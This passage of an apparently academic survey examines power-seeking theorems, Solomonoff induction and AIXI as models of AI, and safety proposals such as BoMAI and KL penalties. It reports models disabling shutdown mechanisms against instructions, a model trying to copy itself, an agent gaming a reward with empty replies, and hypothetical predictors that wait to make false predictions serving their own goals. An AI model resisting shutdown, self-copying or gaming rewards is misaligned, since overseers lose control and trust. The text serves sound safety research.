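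This version requires the agent to be patient. The agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, while it can collect another state's reward repeatedly, but only later. A state counts towards n if its discounted visits add up to more than one. With a discount factor of 0.9, a state that the agent enters on the fifth step and never leaves counts for about 6.6 visits. With a factor of 0.5, a state it enters on the third step and never leaves counts for only half a visit, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the agent to prefer that state to shutdown.

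The random choice of goal is the hardest assumption to defend, and Krakovna and Kramar seem to recognize this, since they list it among the assumptions they would like others to relax. It implies that training teaches the agent nothing about the value of unfamiliar states. Real networks apply learned patterns to new situations, though sometimes they apply the wrong patterns. The coin agent kept heading for the end of the level instead of valuing unfamiliar states at random. Someone who knew what the agent had learned could have predicted that error, but not by counting the goals compatible with its training.

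### From staying on to taking over

The philosopher David Thorstad has made the most detailed case against using these theorems to predict a catastrophe. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argues that such a prediction needs the much stronger claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue something so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. He raises five challenges, which he calls premise shifting, designer neutrality, threat durability, the wise fool problem and amorality.

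Premise shifting means proving one thing and concluding another. In the worked example, let A be cleaning a kitchen, B watering a garden and C seizing control of a city. The agent avoids shutdown with probability 3/4, but the chance that it most wants the city is only 1/4, the same as the chance that it most wants to shut down. Two thirds of the agents that avoid shutdown do so for harmless work. A defender of the argument can answer that even the gardening agent has to resist if people try to switch it off. That is true if the second move involves resisting people, but then the danger depends on how much force the resistance takes, which the example doesn't specify. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents.

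A 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares deals with resources directly. It divides the universe into regions and gives the agent a utility for each. An agent that doesn't care about a region will take resources from it whenever that produces more utility elsewhere. Even if events in the region can change the agent's utility by up to 10 units, it will still take the resources for a gain of 12 elsewhere. Thorstad accepts this but finds it unsurprising, comparing the agent's attitude to his own lack of concern for the coffee beans he grinds. The model doesn't show that the agent will care little about the region where people live, since whoever sets up the agent chooses how much it cares about each region.

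Designer neutrality is a problem because designers don't pick from the 24 assignments blindly. Suppose they want shutdown to be the best outcome and succeed in 95% of systems, while the other 5% get one of the 24 assignments at random. Then 3.75% of systems avoid shutdown. If designers succeed only half the time, the figure is 37.5%. The factor of 3/4 comes from the theorem in both cases, but the forecast depends mostly on how often designers succeed, which the theorem does not address. Turner and colleagues conceded that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but said it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking.

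Thorstad's challenge about durability is a stronger objection to the method of counting. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of connected states that the agent can never leave and where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has nine states in the worked example, the best end state is there with probability 9/12, so most agents would now choose to go there. But a sensible agent would surely see that the nine states are much alike and value them about equally, so adding Dreamland wouldn't be an easy way to make AI safe. A and B might be just as similar to the agent, so one can't infer its choices from the number of states in a model without knowing which differences it cares about.

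The wise fool problem is that the theorems assume agents intelligent enough to overpower humanity but model them with simple forms of reinforcement learning. This challenge seems weaker, because the mathematics doesn't require a simple mind. A ranking of end states can summarize the result of any amount of thought. Amorality is a better objection, because the theorems leave out whether an agent understands that disempowering people is wrong and cares that it is. Existing models can reproduce many human moral judgments, but Thorstad treats whether they are motivated to act on those judgments as a separate question.

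A later version of the argument, in Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), permutes the values of a person who could help an old woman across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. If the person values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500, then a crime has the highest value in 18 of the 24 possible arrangements. Nobody would conclude that the person has a 75% chance of committing one, because the person's values come from upbringing and character rather than random assignment. The permutations don't help to settle whether training shapes an AI's values as reliably, which is open to dispute.

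### What random goals have in common

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow grants the assumption Thorstad rejects, that an agent's desires are drawn at random, and still finds few aims that such agents would share. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn from the space of all possible desires. No possible outcome is more likely than another to satisfy them, and how much Sia wants one outcome gives no information about how much Sia wants any other.

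In any single decision between two options, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other, even if one is to gather resources and the other is to do nothing. With n options, each has at least a 1/2^(n−1) chance of being the best, which is one in eight when there are four. Gallow finds three biases, which appear when there are more than two options or a series of choices.

- Sia tends to choose acts that leave less to chance. The average of many possible outcomes is rarely extreme, so an uncertain act is less likely to come out on top. The effect can be small. In one illustration, three acts have chances of 38%, 33% and 29%.
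- Sia tends to choose acts that allow more choices later. If it can take today's prize or wait for one of three others, waiting leads to the best prize with probability 3/4, just as in the shutdown example.
- Sia tends to keep its desires in many simple cases. Suppose that with changed desires it would take outcome a, while with its present ones it could take a or b. If it values the three resulting histories independently and from the same distribution, the best of them involves keeping its desires with probability 2/3.

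Survival, better thinking, new technology and resources are not on the list. In another of Gallow's examples, the second bias favors risking death. Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so Sia will probably play. The option with fewer choices is shutdown in Turner's example and the safe option here.

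Gallow also distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people with their goals, but most don't try to become billionaires, because the attempt would demand too much and would probably fail. An act can also be more likely than another and still be unlikely. Even if people asked for a number up to a billion prefer round numbers, any given person is unlikely to pick 500,000,000. In a reply to commenters on a draft, Gallow added that the first two biases can conflict for plans to gain power. There may be more such plans, but they also leave more to chance, and he did not know which effect would be stronger.

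Southan, Ward and Semler contest even the bias towards keeping desires. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), they argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that has dropped a goal no longer has that goal to fail at. They may be right about what rationality requires, but that would not change the behavior of a system built to rate every plan, including plans to alter itself, by its present goals.

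Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replies to both critics. Tarsney studies agents that maximize expected utility in decision trees, with any utility function over the final outcomes, and concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But we often can't rank an agent's options by power. If one move gives access to outcomes 1 and 2 and another to outcomes 3 and 4, neither offers more power in a sense that holds across goals, and we can't predict the choice without knowing what the agent wants.

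The claim is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute power. Suppose the shutdown example had a third move that let the agent bring about any of the four end states. If making that move did not itself reduce utility, it would be at least as good as the others under every utility function, so there would be no need to count permutations. The theorems are therefore most informative about the most capable agents, which are also the ones their advocates worry about most. But the agent still has to be an expected utility maximizer, and Tarsney is skeptical of the argument that training pressure will make every capable system one.

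Tarsney also has a partial answer to designer neutrality. A tendency across most possible goals is a default that designers have to remove, and it may be hard to confirm before deployment that they have. The theorems are therefore a reason to check for such tendencies, which is a more modest use than forecasting. Tarsney thinks it is unclear whether removing them will be hard.

### How steadily trained systems pursue goals

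All these arguments except the one about retargetable procedures assume an agent with a stable ranking of outcomes. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for such rankings in language models in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They showed each model many pairs of described outcomes, asked which it preferred in each pair, and fitted a utility to each outcome. Larger models answered more consistently, with fewer cyclic preferences, and their preferences between gambles were closer to those of an expected utility maximizer.

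These results support the assumption that models rank outcomes, but they are evidence against the assumption that the ranking is random. As models became more capable, their utilities became more alike, probably because companies train them on similar text. People would not always endorse the shared values; some models, for example, valued lives in certain countries above lives in others. It makes more sense to predict what such a model will do by measuring its preferences than by counting all the preferences it could have had. However, the questions mostly recorded stated choices, and a model that ranks outcomes consistently may still not work towards the one it ranks highest during a long task.

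*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele et al., 2026) studied how models fail when they repeat the same task. It divided a model's error into bias, which is the same in every attempt, and variance, which differs between attempts, and called the share due to variance "incoherence". Suppose a model should set a thermostat to 20 degrees. If it always chooses 23, its incoherence is 0. If it chooses 17 half the time and 23 the other half, its incoherence is 1. An agent that consistently pursued the wrong goal would show mostly bias.

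The longer models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their failures became, across all the tasks and models measured. Size had mixed effects, but in several settings larger models were more incoherent. In a separate experiment with small networks trained to imitate an optimizer, the larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance, so they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

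This is evidence against treating today's models as optimal policies with an unintended reward function. It offers limited reassurance, however, because incoherence is measured as the share of error due to variance. If squared bias falls from 9 to 1 and variance from 4 to 2, total error falls from 13 to 3, but incoherence rises from 31% to 67%. A model could therefore become more incoherent by this measure while getting better at everything it does. Most of the tasks tested also gave models little to gain from acquiring power.

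Other researchers have tested for instrumental goals directly. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (Yufei He and colleagues, 2025) describes cases in which a model told to make money tried to copy itself. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave models simple tasks on a computer that was due to shut down before they finished. Several models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism even though they were instructed not to interfere with it. In some conditions, models did so in up to 97% of runs.

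These models did what the theorems predict, though possibly for a different reason. Shutdown would have stopped them from finishing their task, which could explain their resistance without assuming that they were keeping other options open. How often they resisted also depended on how clearly the instruction to allow shutdown was worded and where it appeared in the prompt. This is hard to reconcile with a fixed ranking of outcomes in which shutdown comes low, though a model could disable an off switch without having such a ranking.

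## Ideal prediction, limits on capability and language models

The arguments about reward and power depend on an agent's goals, which are hard to establish for a trained system. Prediction is easier to compare with the ideal because developers train language models largely to predict the next token, Solomonoff induction is the ideal method for that task, and a model's errors are measurable. Some researchers use Solomonoff induction to explain why language models are so capable, and others use AIXI to define the limit of what any machine could achieve.

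### The price of not knowing the right program

The ideal predictor's main guarantee is the limit, met earlier, on how much more log loss a mixture can suffer than any of its members. Sterkenburg derives it in two lines of algebra. Let ν(x) be the probability that one member of the mixture gives to a whole sequence x, and let w be that member's starting weight. The mixture's own probability for x, written ξ(x), is the weighted sum over all members. No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one term:

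```
ξ(x) ≥ w × ν(x)
−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ ν(x) + log₂(1/w)
```

Taking −log₂ of both sides reverses the inequality and turns each probability into a total log loss, so the mixture's extra loss is at most log₂(1/w) bits.

Under the universal prior, a predictor with a 1,000-bit program has a weight of about 2^−1000, so Solomonoff induction loses at most about 1,000 bits more in total than that predictor. Over a million binary symbols, that averages at most about 0.001 bits per symbol. The bound is useless for the first 500 symbols, because giving every symbol a probability of 1/2 loses only 500 bits. It limits only the total loss, so the largest losses could all come at the moments that matter most.

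The proof works for any data, even if an opponent chooses every symbol. It also doesn't require unlimited computation. A forecaster who averages a million ordinary prediction programs with equal weights loses at most 20 bits more than the best of them. This limit result therefore carries over exactly to bounded agents, but it limits their loss only relative to the programs in the mixture.

A trained language model is a much larger program than the one in the example. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters takes 16 billion bits to write down, so the guarantee against it is vacuous for any file shorter than two gigabytes. The model has an initial advantage because its parameters store facts from its training data, and the ideal predictor starts without them.

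*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* removes this head start by giving the ideal predictor access to all the information its users already have. The full text of *Hamlet* takes more than a million bits, but a computer with internet access can fetch it with a command of 28 characters, or 224 bits. With this access, the ideal predictor's extra loss against a rival is limited, up to a constant, by how much information the rival's code contains about the data beyond what was already available. A rival can therefore do much better than the ideal predictor only if its code contains some of the answers. Adding a long list of random numbers makes the code longer but gives the rival no advantage.

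### A ceiling on average performance

*From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein and colleagues, studies the path from human-level AI to superintelligence, defined as a system that outperforms large groups of experts at almost everything. The paper uses AIXI as an upper bound, which requires no assumption linking AIXI to real systems, because AIXI's score is the maximum over all policies, including a language model's.

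Physics has limits of the same kind. No engine that takes heat from a source at 600 kelvin and releases it at 300 kelvin can turn more than half of that heat into work, whether or not it resembles the theory's ideal engine. But the thermodynamic limit applies to each engine separately, while AIXI's applies only to average performance over all computable worlds.

The ceiling applies to an average over worlds, so it is a very weak limit on performance in any particular one. Suppose the actual world has a weight of 2^−100. A machine that received the maximum reward here, while AIXI received nothing, would gain about 8 × 10^−31 in the average and could easily lose more than that in other worlds. The ceiling therefore allows any level of performance in this world. According to Genewein and colleagues, AIXI is sure to beat more specialized algorithms only as the set of benchmarks grows towards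 all computable tasks.

They add that AIXI is a learning method, so the fair comparison is with a network's architecture and training algorithm. Anyone who wants to compare AIXI with a trained model should first give AIXI the same training data.

Someone could instead average only over tasks that people care about. Genewein and colleagues consider this, but strictly restricting the tasks would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. A milder option is to change the tasks' weights by choosing another universal machine. Either change alters the upper limit on capability, so a forecaster has to decide which tasks matter before the theorem is useful.

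The ceiling may also be far too high. Genewein and colleagues set the threshold for superintelligence at outperforming tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. An incomputable agent at the top of the scale does not show whether real machines will stall below that threshold or go far beyond it. Their report also lists physical and logical limits, such as the speed of light and problems that no algorithm can solve, but concludes that these do not easily settle whether a superintelligence could cure aging or simulate a human brain.

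Genewein and colleagues estimate the pace of progress from trends, without using AIXI. They multiply yearly growth factors of about 1.5 from better hardware, 2.5 from investment and 3 from better algorithms, and round the result down to a tenfold yearly increase in effective computing power.

### How training on many tasks can produce Bayesian prediction

AIXI connects more directly to current practice through how developers train predictors. Suppose that half of a network's training sequences come from a fair coin and half from a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The network receives only the tosses. Among the sequences that begin with three heads, 84% continue with a fourth, and the network minimizes its average log loss by giving a fourth head that probability. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. After three heads, the probability that the coin is biased is 85%, and 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15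 × 0.5 is 0.84.

The network does the calculation in advance, during training, without anyone programming Bayes' rule into it. Researchers call the result an amortized Bayesian predictor. After training, its parameters stay fixed, and it adapts to each new sequence using the part it has already read. Li and Teng (2026) give the general version in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*. If training sequences come from many sources and a sufficiently expressive network reaches the lowest possible log loss, the network makes the same predictions as a Bayesian mixture of those sources, weighted by how often each occurs.

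A network that perfectly predicted data from a mixture of all computable sources, weighted by simplicity, would perform Solomonoff induction. Internet text is a different mixture, so a model that predicted it perfectly would have a prior that reflected what people write, and it might do badly on simple patterns that nobody writes about.

### Experiments with compression and random programs

Prediction and compression are closely related because a standard coding method can store a file in about −log₂ p bits if a predictor gives it probability p. In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2024), Grégoire Delétang and colleagues used this relationship to test Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained mainly on text. Chinchilla compressed patches of images to 43.4% of their original size and recordings of speech to 16.4%. PNG and FLAC, formats designed for images and sound,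 reached 58.5% and 30.3%.

These percentages leave out the model itself, which takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Size matters to the comparison with Solomonoff induction because the universal prior gives longer programs less weight. Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, note that large models compress worse than standard compression programs once their parameters count towards the total. They trained models on 165 gigabytes of text, images or sound, looking for a size at which the total becomes competitive. Even small models could learn several kinds of data, but they generally transferred poorly to kinds they had not been trained on. Chinchilla's success with images therefore doesn't show that learning to predict one kind of data makes any network a general predictor.

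A more direct approach is to train on the outputs of random programs. In 2024 Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues ran random programs of limited length and running time on a universal machine, and trained networks to predict their outputs. In principle, developers could approach ideal prediction by relaxing those limits while enlarging the network and the data, provided that training kept finding nearly optimal networks.

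Aditya Cowsik and colleagues extended this work in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026), where the program generator develops along with the network it helps train. The programs use a tiny language in which every string of instructions runs without a syntax error. Each program also reads random input, so it can produce many different outputs. The network receives only these outputs, as byte sequences, and not the programs.

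Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, review this line of work and apply it to language models. They argue that training a network to predict the next token across varied tasks teaches it to infer the current task from the text it is given. Their argument combines theory with earlier experiments, and how well it describes a given model depends on how close training came to the best possible loss.

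Prediction alone doesn't choose actions, but the ideal agent in Kim and Lee's *A Model-Free Universal AI* acts almost optimally by predicting the total reward that will follow each action. Genewein and colleagues take this as a sign that a predictor could in principle do most of what AIXI does. In *From AGI to ASI*, they suggest that a broadly trained predictor, with added software for search and planning, might take the current approach a long way towards general intelligence. They call the arguments neither complete nor conclusive, and note that today's models still have trouble with continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning. Kim and Lee's proof is about an ideal agent, so it doesn't establish that a language model's predictions about reward are good enough to act on.

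### What a small average error can hide

Training never reaches the lowest possible loss, so it matters how a network behaves when it comes close. Li and Teng prove that the results are reassuring on average but alarming in the worst case.

Suppose a network's total log loss, averaged over the training distribution, is within 0.01 bits of the ideal. Its extra squared error (the squared gaps between predicted and true probabilities, added up over a sequence) is then at most 0.007 on average. Suppose also that an environment always starts with an opening that occurs in only one of every 2^20 training sequences (about one in a million). After that opening, the network could guess at random for the next 10,485 symbols. This would raise its average loss by at most 0.01 bits, because each guess adds at most one bit and the opening is so rare. But its total squared error in that environment would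 exceed 5,000, while the ideal predictor's total would be at most about 14 if the environment had a weight of 2^−20.

This is a constructed example, and Li and Teng do not claim that trained networks behave this way. It shows that a nearly perfect average is no evidence about rare cases. Arguments from AIXI often concern such cases, such as whether an agent that comes across a way to control its reward will correctly predict the result of using it.

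Developers can improve the guarantee for important but rare tasks by collecting or generating more training examples of them. If a family of tasks makes up a thousandth of the training data and the network's overall accuracy is 0.01 bits, Li and Teng's formula limits the extra squared error on that family to about 28, compared with a predictor that knows it faces that family. Raising the share to a tenth at the same overall accuracy lowers the limit to about 3.

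Under the formula, the choice of universal machine also matters more for approximate predictors than for exact ones. If translating programs between two machines lengthens them by at most 10 bits, switching machines can multiply the effect of the network's error by as much as 4^10, or about a million.

### Disputes over the comparison

*Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) denies any general mathematical equivalence between Solomonoff induction and transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Solomonoff induction averages over programs, while a transformer learns a finite set of operations on lists of numbers. The convergence theorem for Solomonoff induction does not automatically extend to transformers.

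*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that good compression alone does little to show that a network approximates Solomonoff induction. It proposes comparing sequences that ordinary compression programs shorten equally well but that differ in the length of the shortest program that can generate them. The binary digits of pi and a sequence of coin tosses would be such a pair. An ordinary compressor can't shorten either, but Solomonoff induction would learn to predict pi with a bounded total loss. A network that could not distinguish the two would still be a good statistical predictor, but a poor approximation of Solomonoff induction. The paper's subtitle also concludes that self-improving AI is not near without methods that construct explicit symbolic models. That doesn't follow from the distinction, because a system could speed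 up AI research without resembling Solomonoff induction.

Sterkenburg finds the label "approximation" nearly empty because it fits any computable method, and also doubts that we can learn much about simplicity from the ideal, although its advocates often use it to justify Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. The guarantee does not depend on simplicity, since the derivation of the loss bound uses only the fact that each predictor has some positive weight. One can even define the same family of universal priors without starting from a distribution that favors short programs.

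Sterkenburg applies this to a 2025 experiment by Chris Mingard and colleagues, who drew random parameters for networks that compute true-or-false functions. Functions that a common compression method could describe briefly appeared exponentially more often than complicated ones. This bias exists before training and may help explain why networks generalize well. Mingard and colleagues saw a similarity with Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg finds the result interesting but thinks the similarity adds nothing to it. Every predictor favors sequences that are simple in some description language, so the useful question is which kinds of data suit this bias.

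*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* replies in part that engineers can't learn which bias to use from experience alone, because past successes support a bias only if one already assumes that new problems will resemble old ones. The paper therefore recommends favoring accessible predictors, meaning those a short program can produce from information people already have. If a better description language is available, its interpreter is part of that information, so the original choice of machine matters less.

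This is a better answer to "simple in which language?" than an appeal to simplicity in general. It doesn't answer Sterkenburg's complaint that the ideal offers little practical guidance, because the guarantee still applies to a predictor with unlimited time, and the paper sets aside the trade-off between computing time and learning from little data. The paper's discussion of neural networks also supports some caution. Even a network trained on the outputs of random programs could do anything on inputs it hasn't seen, so when such networks generalize well, the biases they had before training must be part of the reason. Researchers can measure those biases without deciding whether to call them universal.

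### The malign prior

Solomonoff induction weighs hypotheses by their length, regardless of how long they take to run. In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that this could make the universal prior "malign". Some short programs simulate entire universes, and intelligent life could evolve in a few of them. Suppose a civilization in one of those universes wants to influence other worlds, and works out that someone elsewhere will use the universal prior to make an important decision. The civilization can simulate that person's world and output the same observations up to the decision, then different ones. A program that simulates the civilization's universe and locates this output is then a hypothesis that fits all the evidence so far. If it has enough weight, its false prediction affects the decision.

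Whether the simulation hypothesis has enough weight depends on a few bits. Nobody can calculate the real description lengths, but suppose the physics of the predictor's own world takes 500 bits to describe and the location of its sensors takes another 300. The simulators' physics takes 600 bits, but the location of the right simulation takes only 190, because they simulate only worlds with important decision-makers in them. The false hypothesis is then ten bits shorter than the true one and has about a thousand times its weight. If the location of the simulation took 210 bits, the true hypothesis would have that advantage instead.

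The loss bound limits how many confident mistakes the ideal predictor can make. In this example the true hypothesis has a weight of 2^−800, so the predictor's total extra loss is at most 800 bits. Each time it gives the truth a probability of one in a thousand, it adds about ten bits to that loss, so it can make about 80 such mistakes, but the simulators decide when they happen.

Cole Wyeth was skeptical at first, reasoning that if the universal prior gives real weight to the possibility that its user is in a simulation, then so should we, and no attack has taken place. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) explains why Wyeth later found the argument more plausible. Solomonoff induction does not assume that it runs on a computer inside the world it predicts. Under its prior, its observations could just as well come from the inside of a star, so it needs many bits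 to specify that they come from a sensor built by intelligent beings. The simulators' hypothesis already includes much of that specification, so it needs fewer additional bits. On this account, the weakness comes both from placing the predictor outside its world and from giving it unlimited computation.

Wyeth still has many reservations about the argument, which requires the simulators' universe to have simple physics and produce intelligent life fairly quickly. Its inhabitants must care about influencing other possible universes and have enough computing power for a huge number of simulations. The person making the decision must also be able to work out what the simulators want, and the simulation hypothesis loses weight with every important moment at which nothing strange happens. Wyeth concluded that the argument has no obvious logical flaw, but guessed that the universal prior is probably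 not malign in practice. Wyeth has also called the argument an unnecessarily complicated example of how a bad prior can prevent exploration, which Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors show more simply.

Limits on computation would change the argument considerably. Suppose each doubling of a program's running time halves its weight. A hypothesis that takes 10^100 steps would lose 332 bits, far more than the ten-bit advantage in the example. A full simulation of the predictor's own world would suffer a similar penalty, so fast programs that predict observations without simulating any physics would outweigh both. In the discussion of Wyeth's post, one participant defended a predictor that averages over programs with a fixed maximum length and running time and has a similar bound on its total loss. Another replied that this predictor's search might find a more efficient predictor with goals of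 its own, which could wait indefinitely before making a false prediction that served those goals.

A commenter in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* pointed out that, in general, the malign prior argument works only if understanding a prior well enough to manipulate it takes less computing power than using it. Someone else replied that such gaps are common, because algorithms for the same problem often differ enormously in efficiency. That seems right for crude searches through programs, but the gap should shrink as the outer search becomes more efficient.

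David Matolcsi doubts that the malign-prior argument needs Solomonoff induction. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* replaces that argument with a more general one. If the general argument works, limiting computation would not remove the problem, since a bounded system could reason about possible simulators without simulating them.

Ordinary training would hardly penalize a predictor that gave false answers only at rare, important moments. Each confidently false prediction incurs about ten times the penalty of a random guess in Li and Teng's example, but the predictor could still make a thousand of them after the rare opening with little total penalty. Developers worried about this would have to test rare, high-stakes situations directly, whether or not they believe in simulated universes.

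## Safety guarantees and impossibility proofs

A theorem about an ideal agent can provide a useful warning even if real systems resemble the agent only most of the time. Suppose a company's system makes a million decisions a day and departs from the ideal in ten of them. If a theorem shows that the ideal agent seeks control of its reward, the company has good reason to test its system for the same tendency. A theorem showing that the ideal agent never seeks such control would not cover those ten decisions, and one of them may be enough to cause harm.

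The situations in which a safety rule fails are also unlikely to be random. A system that searches for the plan with the highest reward, subject to the rule, will tend to find plans that the rule should have excluded but didn't. A rule that works in 99.999% of possible situations can therefore fail much more often when a capable system is searching this way. A mistaken guarantee is also more harmful than a mistaken warning, because a company that trusts it may drop its other precautions, whereas acting on a mistaken warning wastes some effort.

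### An agent in a sealed room

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020) described BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), the first algorithm they knew of that would be generally intelligent but, in the limit, indifferent to power over the outside world.

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room, where it exchanges text with a human operator. After each message, the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. To leave, the operator presses a button that ends the episode before the door opens, and any remaining steps give a reward of 0. BoMAI chooses its actions only to increase its reward in the current episode. Its messages can affect the outside world only through the operator, after the door has opened. By then the episode's rewards are fixed, so BoMAI would gain nothing by taking over the world to tamper with its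 reward.

A second person, the mentor, explores for BoMAI by choosing all the actions in some episodes, which become rarer as BoMAI has less left to learn. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually collects at least as much reward as the mentor would, less an arbitrarily small margin.

The room makes power over the outside world useless to BoMAI, but BoMAI also has to believe this. It might instead adopt a version of the signal hypothesis, in which its reward is whatever number the computer's memory ends up holding. It could then try to trick the operator so that, after leaving the room, they start a process that overwrites the memory with higher rewards.

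Cohen and colleagues change the prior to rule this hypothesis out. Each hypothesis is a program that can use unlimited memory between episodes. During an episode, when it outputs observations and rewards, it can write only to a fixed number of memory cells, and each cell multiplies its prior weight by a factor β, which is less than 1. A program that models the outside world as frozen until the episode ends can compute changes to that world between episodes. A program in which the episode's rewards depend on what BoMAI's actions do outside has to compute those effects during the episode, which should take extra cells. If β is 1/2, 100 extra cells divide a program's weight by about 10^30.

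Cohen and colleagues call a hypothesis benign if the episode's rewards don't depend on outside events that BoMAI's actions in that episode cause. They prove that as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign hypotheses approaches 1. For any particular β, the probability may be less than 1, and the theorem doesn't specify by which episode the change will happen. Lowering β also increases the evidence BoMAI needs to favor the true hypothesis over a cruder one that uses fewer cells. If the true hypothesis needs ten more cells and β is 1/1,000, the evidence has to favor it by a factor of 10^30 to make up the difference.

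The proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate hypothesis that isn't benign needs more memory cells than the true one. If even one compact program breaks this rule, BoMAI could adopt it. As evidence, Cohen and colleagues looked at OpenAI Gym, a public leaderboard of learning agents, and found that among agents with above-median scores, memory use rose with the size of the environment. This makes it plausible that modeling more of the world usually takes more memory, but the theorem requires that it always does. The proof also assumes that BoMAI's hypotheses include the true world and the mentor's true policy, and that nobody tampers with the computer.

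Trained language models meet few of these conditions. Developers often train them in separate episodes, but training adjusts a single network instead of choosing the most probable program. It also doesn't normally penalize the network for memory used to model the outside world. Companies connect many models to the internet, because an assistant confined to a sealed room is much less useful.

Cohen and colleagues have only an informal argument that BoMAI is safe before it becomes unambitious. It never observes the outside world directly, so they expect it to learn that an open door ends its rewards well before it knows enough about that world to make elaborate plans. Language models learn about the world first, because they are trained on text before reinforcement learning begins.

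A later version of the work, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), still calls BoMAI impractical and compares it to minimax, the exhaustive search that practical chess programs later built on. The comparison fits the design idea, since developers can limit how far ahead a system's rewards reach without using the rest of the algorithm, but doing so would not give them the theorem's guarantee.

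### Staying close to an imitator

Developers commonly train a language model to predict human text, then train it further with rewards while penalizing it for moving too far from the original model. The penalty is meant to stop the system from doing certain terrible things that people would not do, since the original model imitates people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this reasoning fails for advanced agents.

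The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new policy's actions, of the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the new policy gives an action and the probability the original model gives it. Suppose people never take an action, but the model that imitates them gives it a probability of 1/1,000 because it can't rule the action out. An agent that always takes the action has a divergence of only about 10 bits from the imitator, but an infinite divergence from the people. The imitator may be very good, since the people's divergence from it is only 0.0014 bits.

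Cohen and colleagues prove that an ideal Bayesian imitator always leaves gaps of this kind. Any hypothesis about how people behave can be given an extra clause under which they switch to pursuing reward the first time some event happens. The two versions make identical predictions until the event, so no earlier data can distinguish them. If the clause adds 100 bits to the program, the new version keeps at least 2^−100 of the original's weight. Since this holds for every hypothesis, the imitator must assign a probability of at least about 2^−100 to people suddenly becoming reward maximizers. By the same inequality that bounds the ideal predictor's loss, an agent that waits for the event and then switches incurs a total penalty of at most about 100 bits. Over a million actions, that is 0.0001 bits per action.

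The clause can be short because it mainly has to describe the event and the reward, and adding up rewards takes very little code. Using better-behaved people does not lengthen the clause, but using more training data does, because the simplest event that has never happened becomes harder to describe. The length of that description grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit, so it eventually grows more slowly than even the logarithm of the logarithm of the agent's age. The result is dangerous only if getting nearly the maximum reward requires something harmful and the agent is capable enough to find it.

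Cohen and colleagues then looked for the same effect in Mixtral, an open language model trained only to predict text. Mixtral wrote a student's side of a conversation, and an agent built on Mixtral learned to write the teacher's side. The agent got more reward when a separate program rated the student's replies as more positive. Each conversation had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). With 10 nats, the agent could always do something that Mixtral would do in only about one conversation in 22,000.

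With a budget of 20 nats, the agent playing the teacher learned to give empty replies. The student's replies were then empty too, which the rating program scored as neutral, for a reward of 0.5, and the empty turns left room for many more rewards. The agent used most of its budget on the first few empty replies. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so continuing used almost none of the budget. The agents with 10 nats did the same less consistently. When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts, it preferred the original Mixtral to the 10-nat agents 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agents 89% of the time.

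Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 would have a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agents moved further from people than from the model of people, as the theory predicts. The evidence comes from only seven training runs, and the researchers discarded one of the 10-nat runs because the agent had not learned to get much reward. The experiment also doesn't test an important step in the argument, that reward-maximizing plans are generally simple enough that an imitator would fail to rule them out, because silence is simple whether or not it earns the most reward. The result does support a warning that training with rewards can find simple, inhuman behavior that an imitator has failed to rule out.

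The paper also proposes a remedy, a "pessimistic" imitator that keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If one hypothesis gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.4 and 0.6, the imitator uses 0.4 and 0.3. With the remaining probability of 0.3, it asks a person for help. If the set contains the true hypothesis, the imitator is guaranteed never to give an action a higher probability than people do. An agent's KL divergence from people is then no greater than its KL divergence from the imitator.

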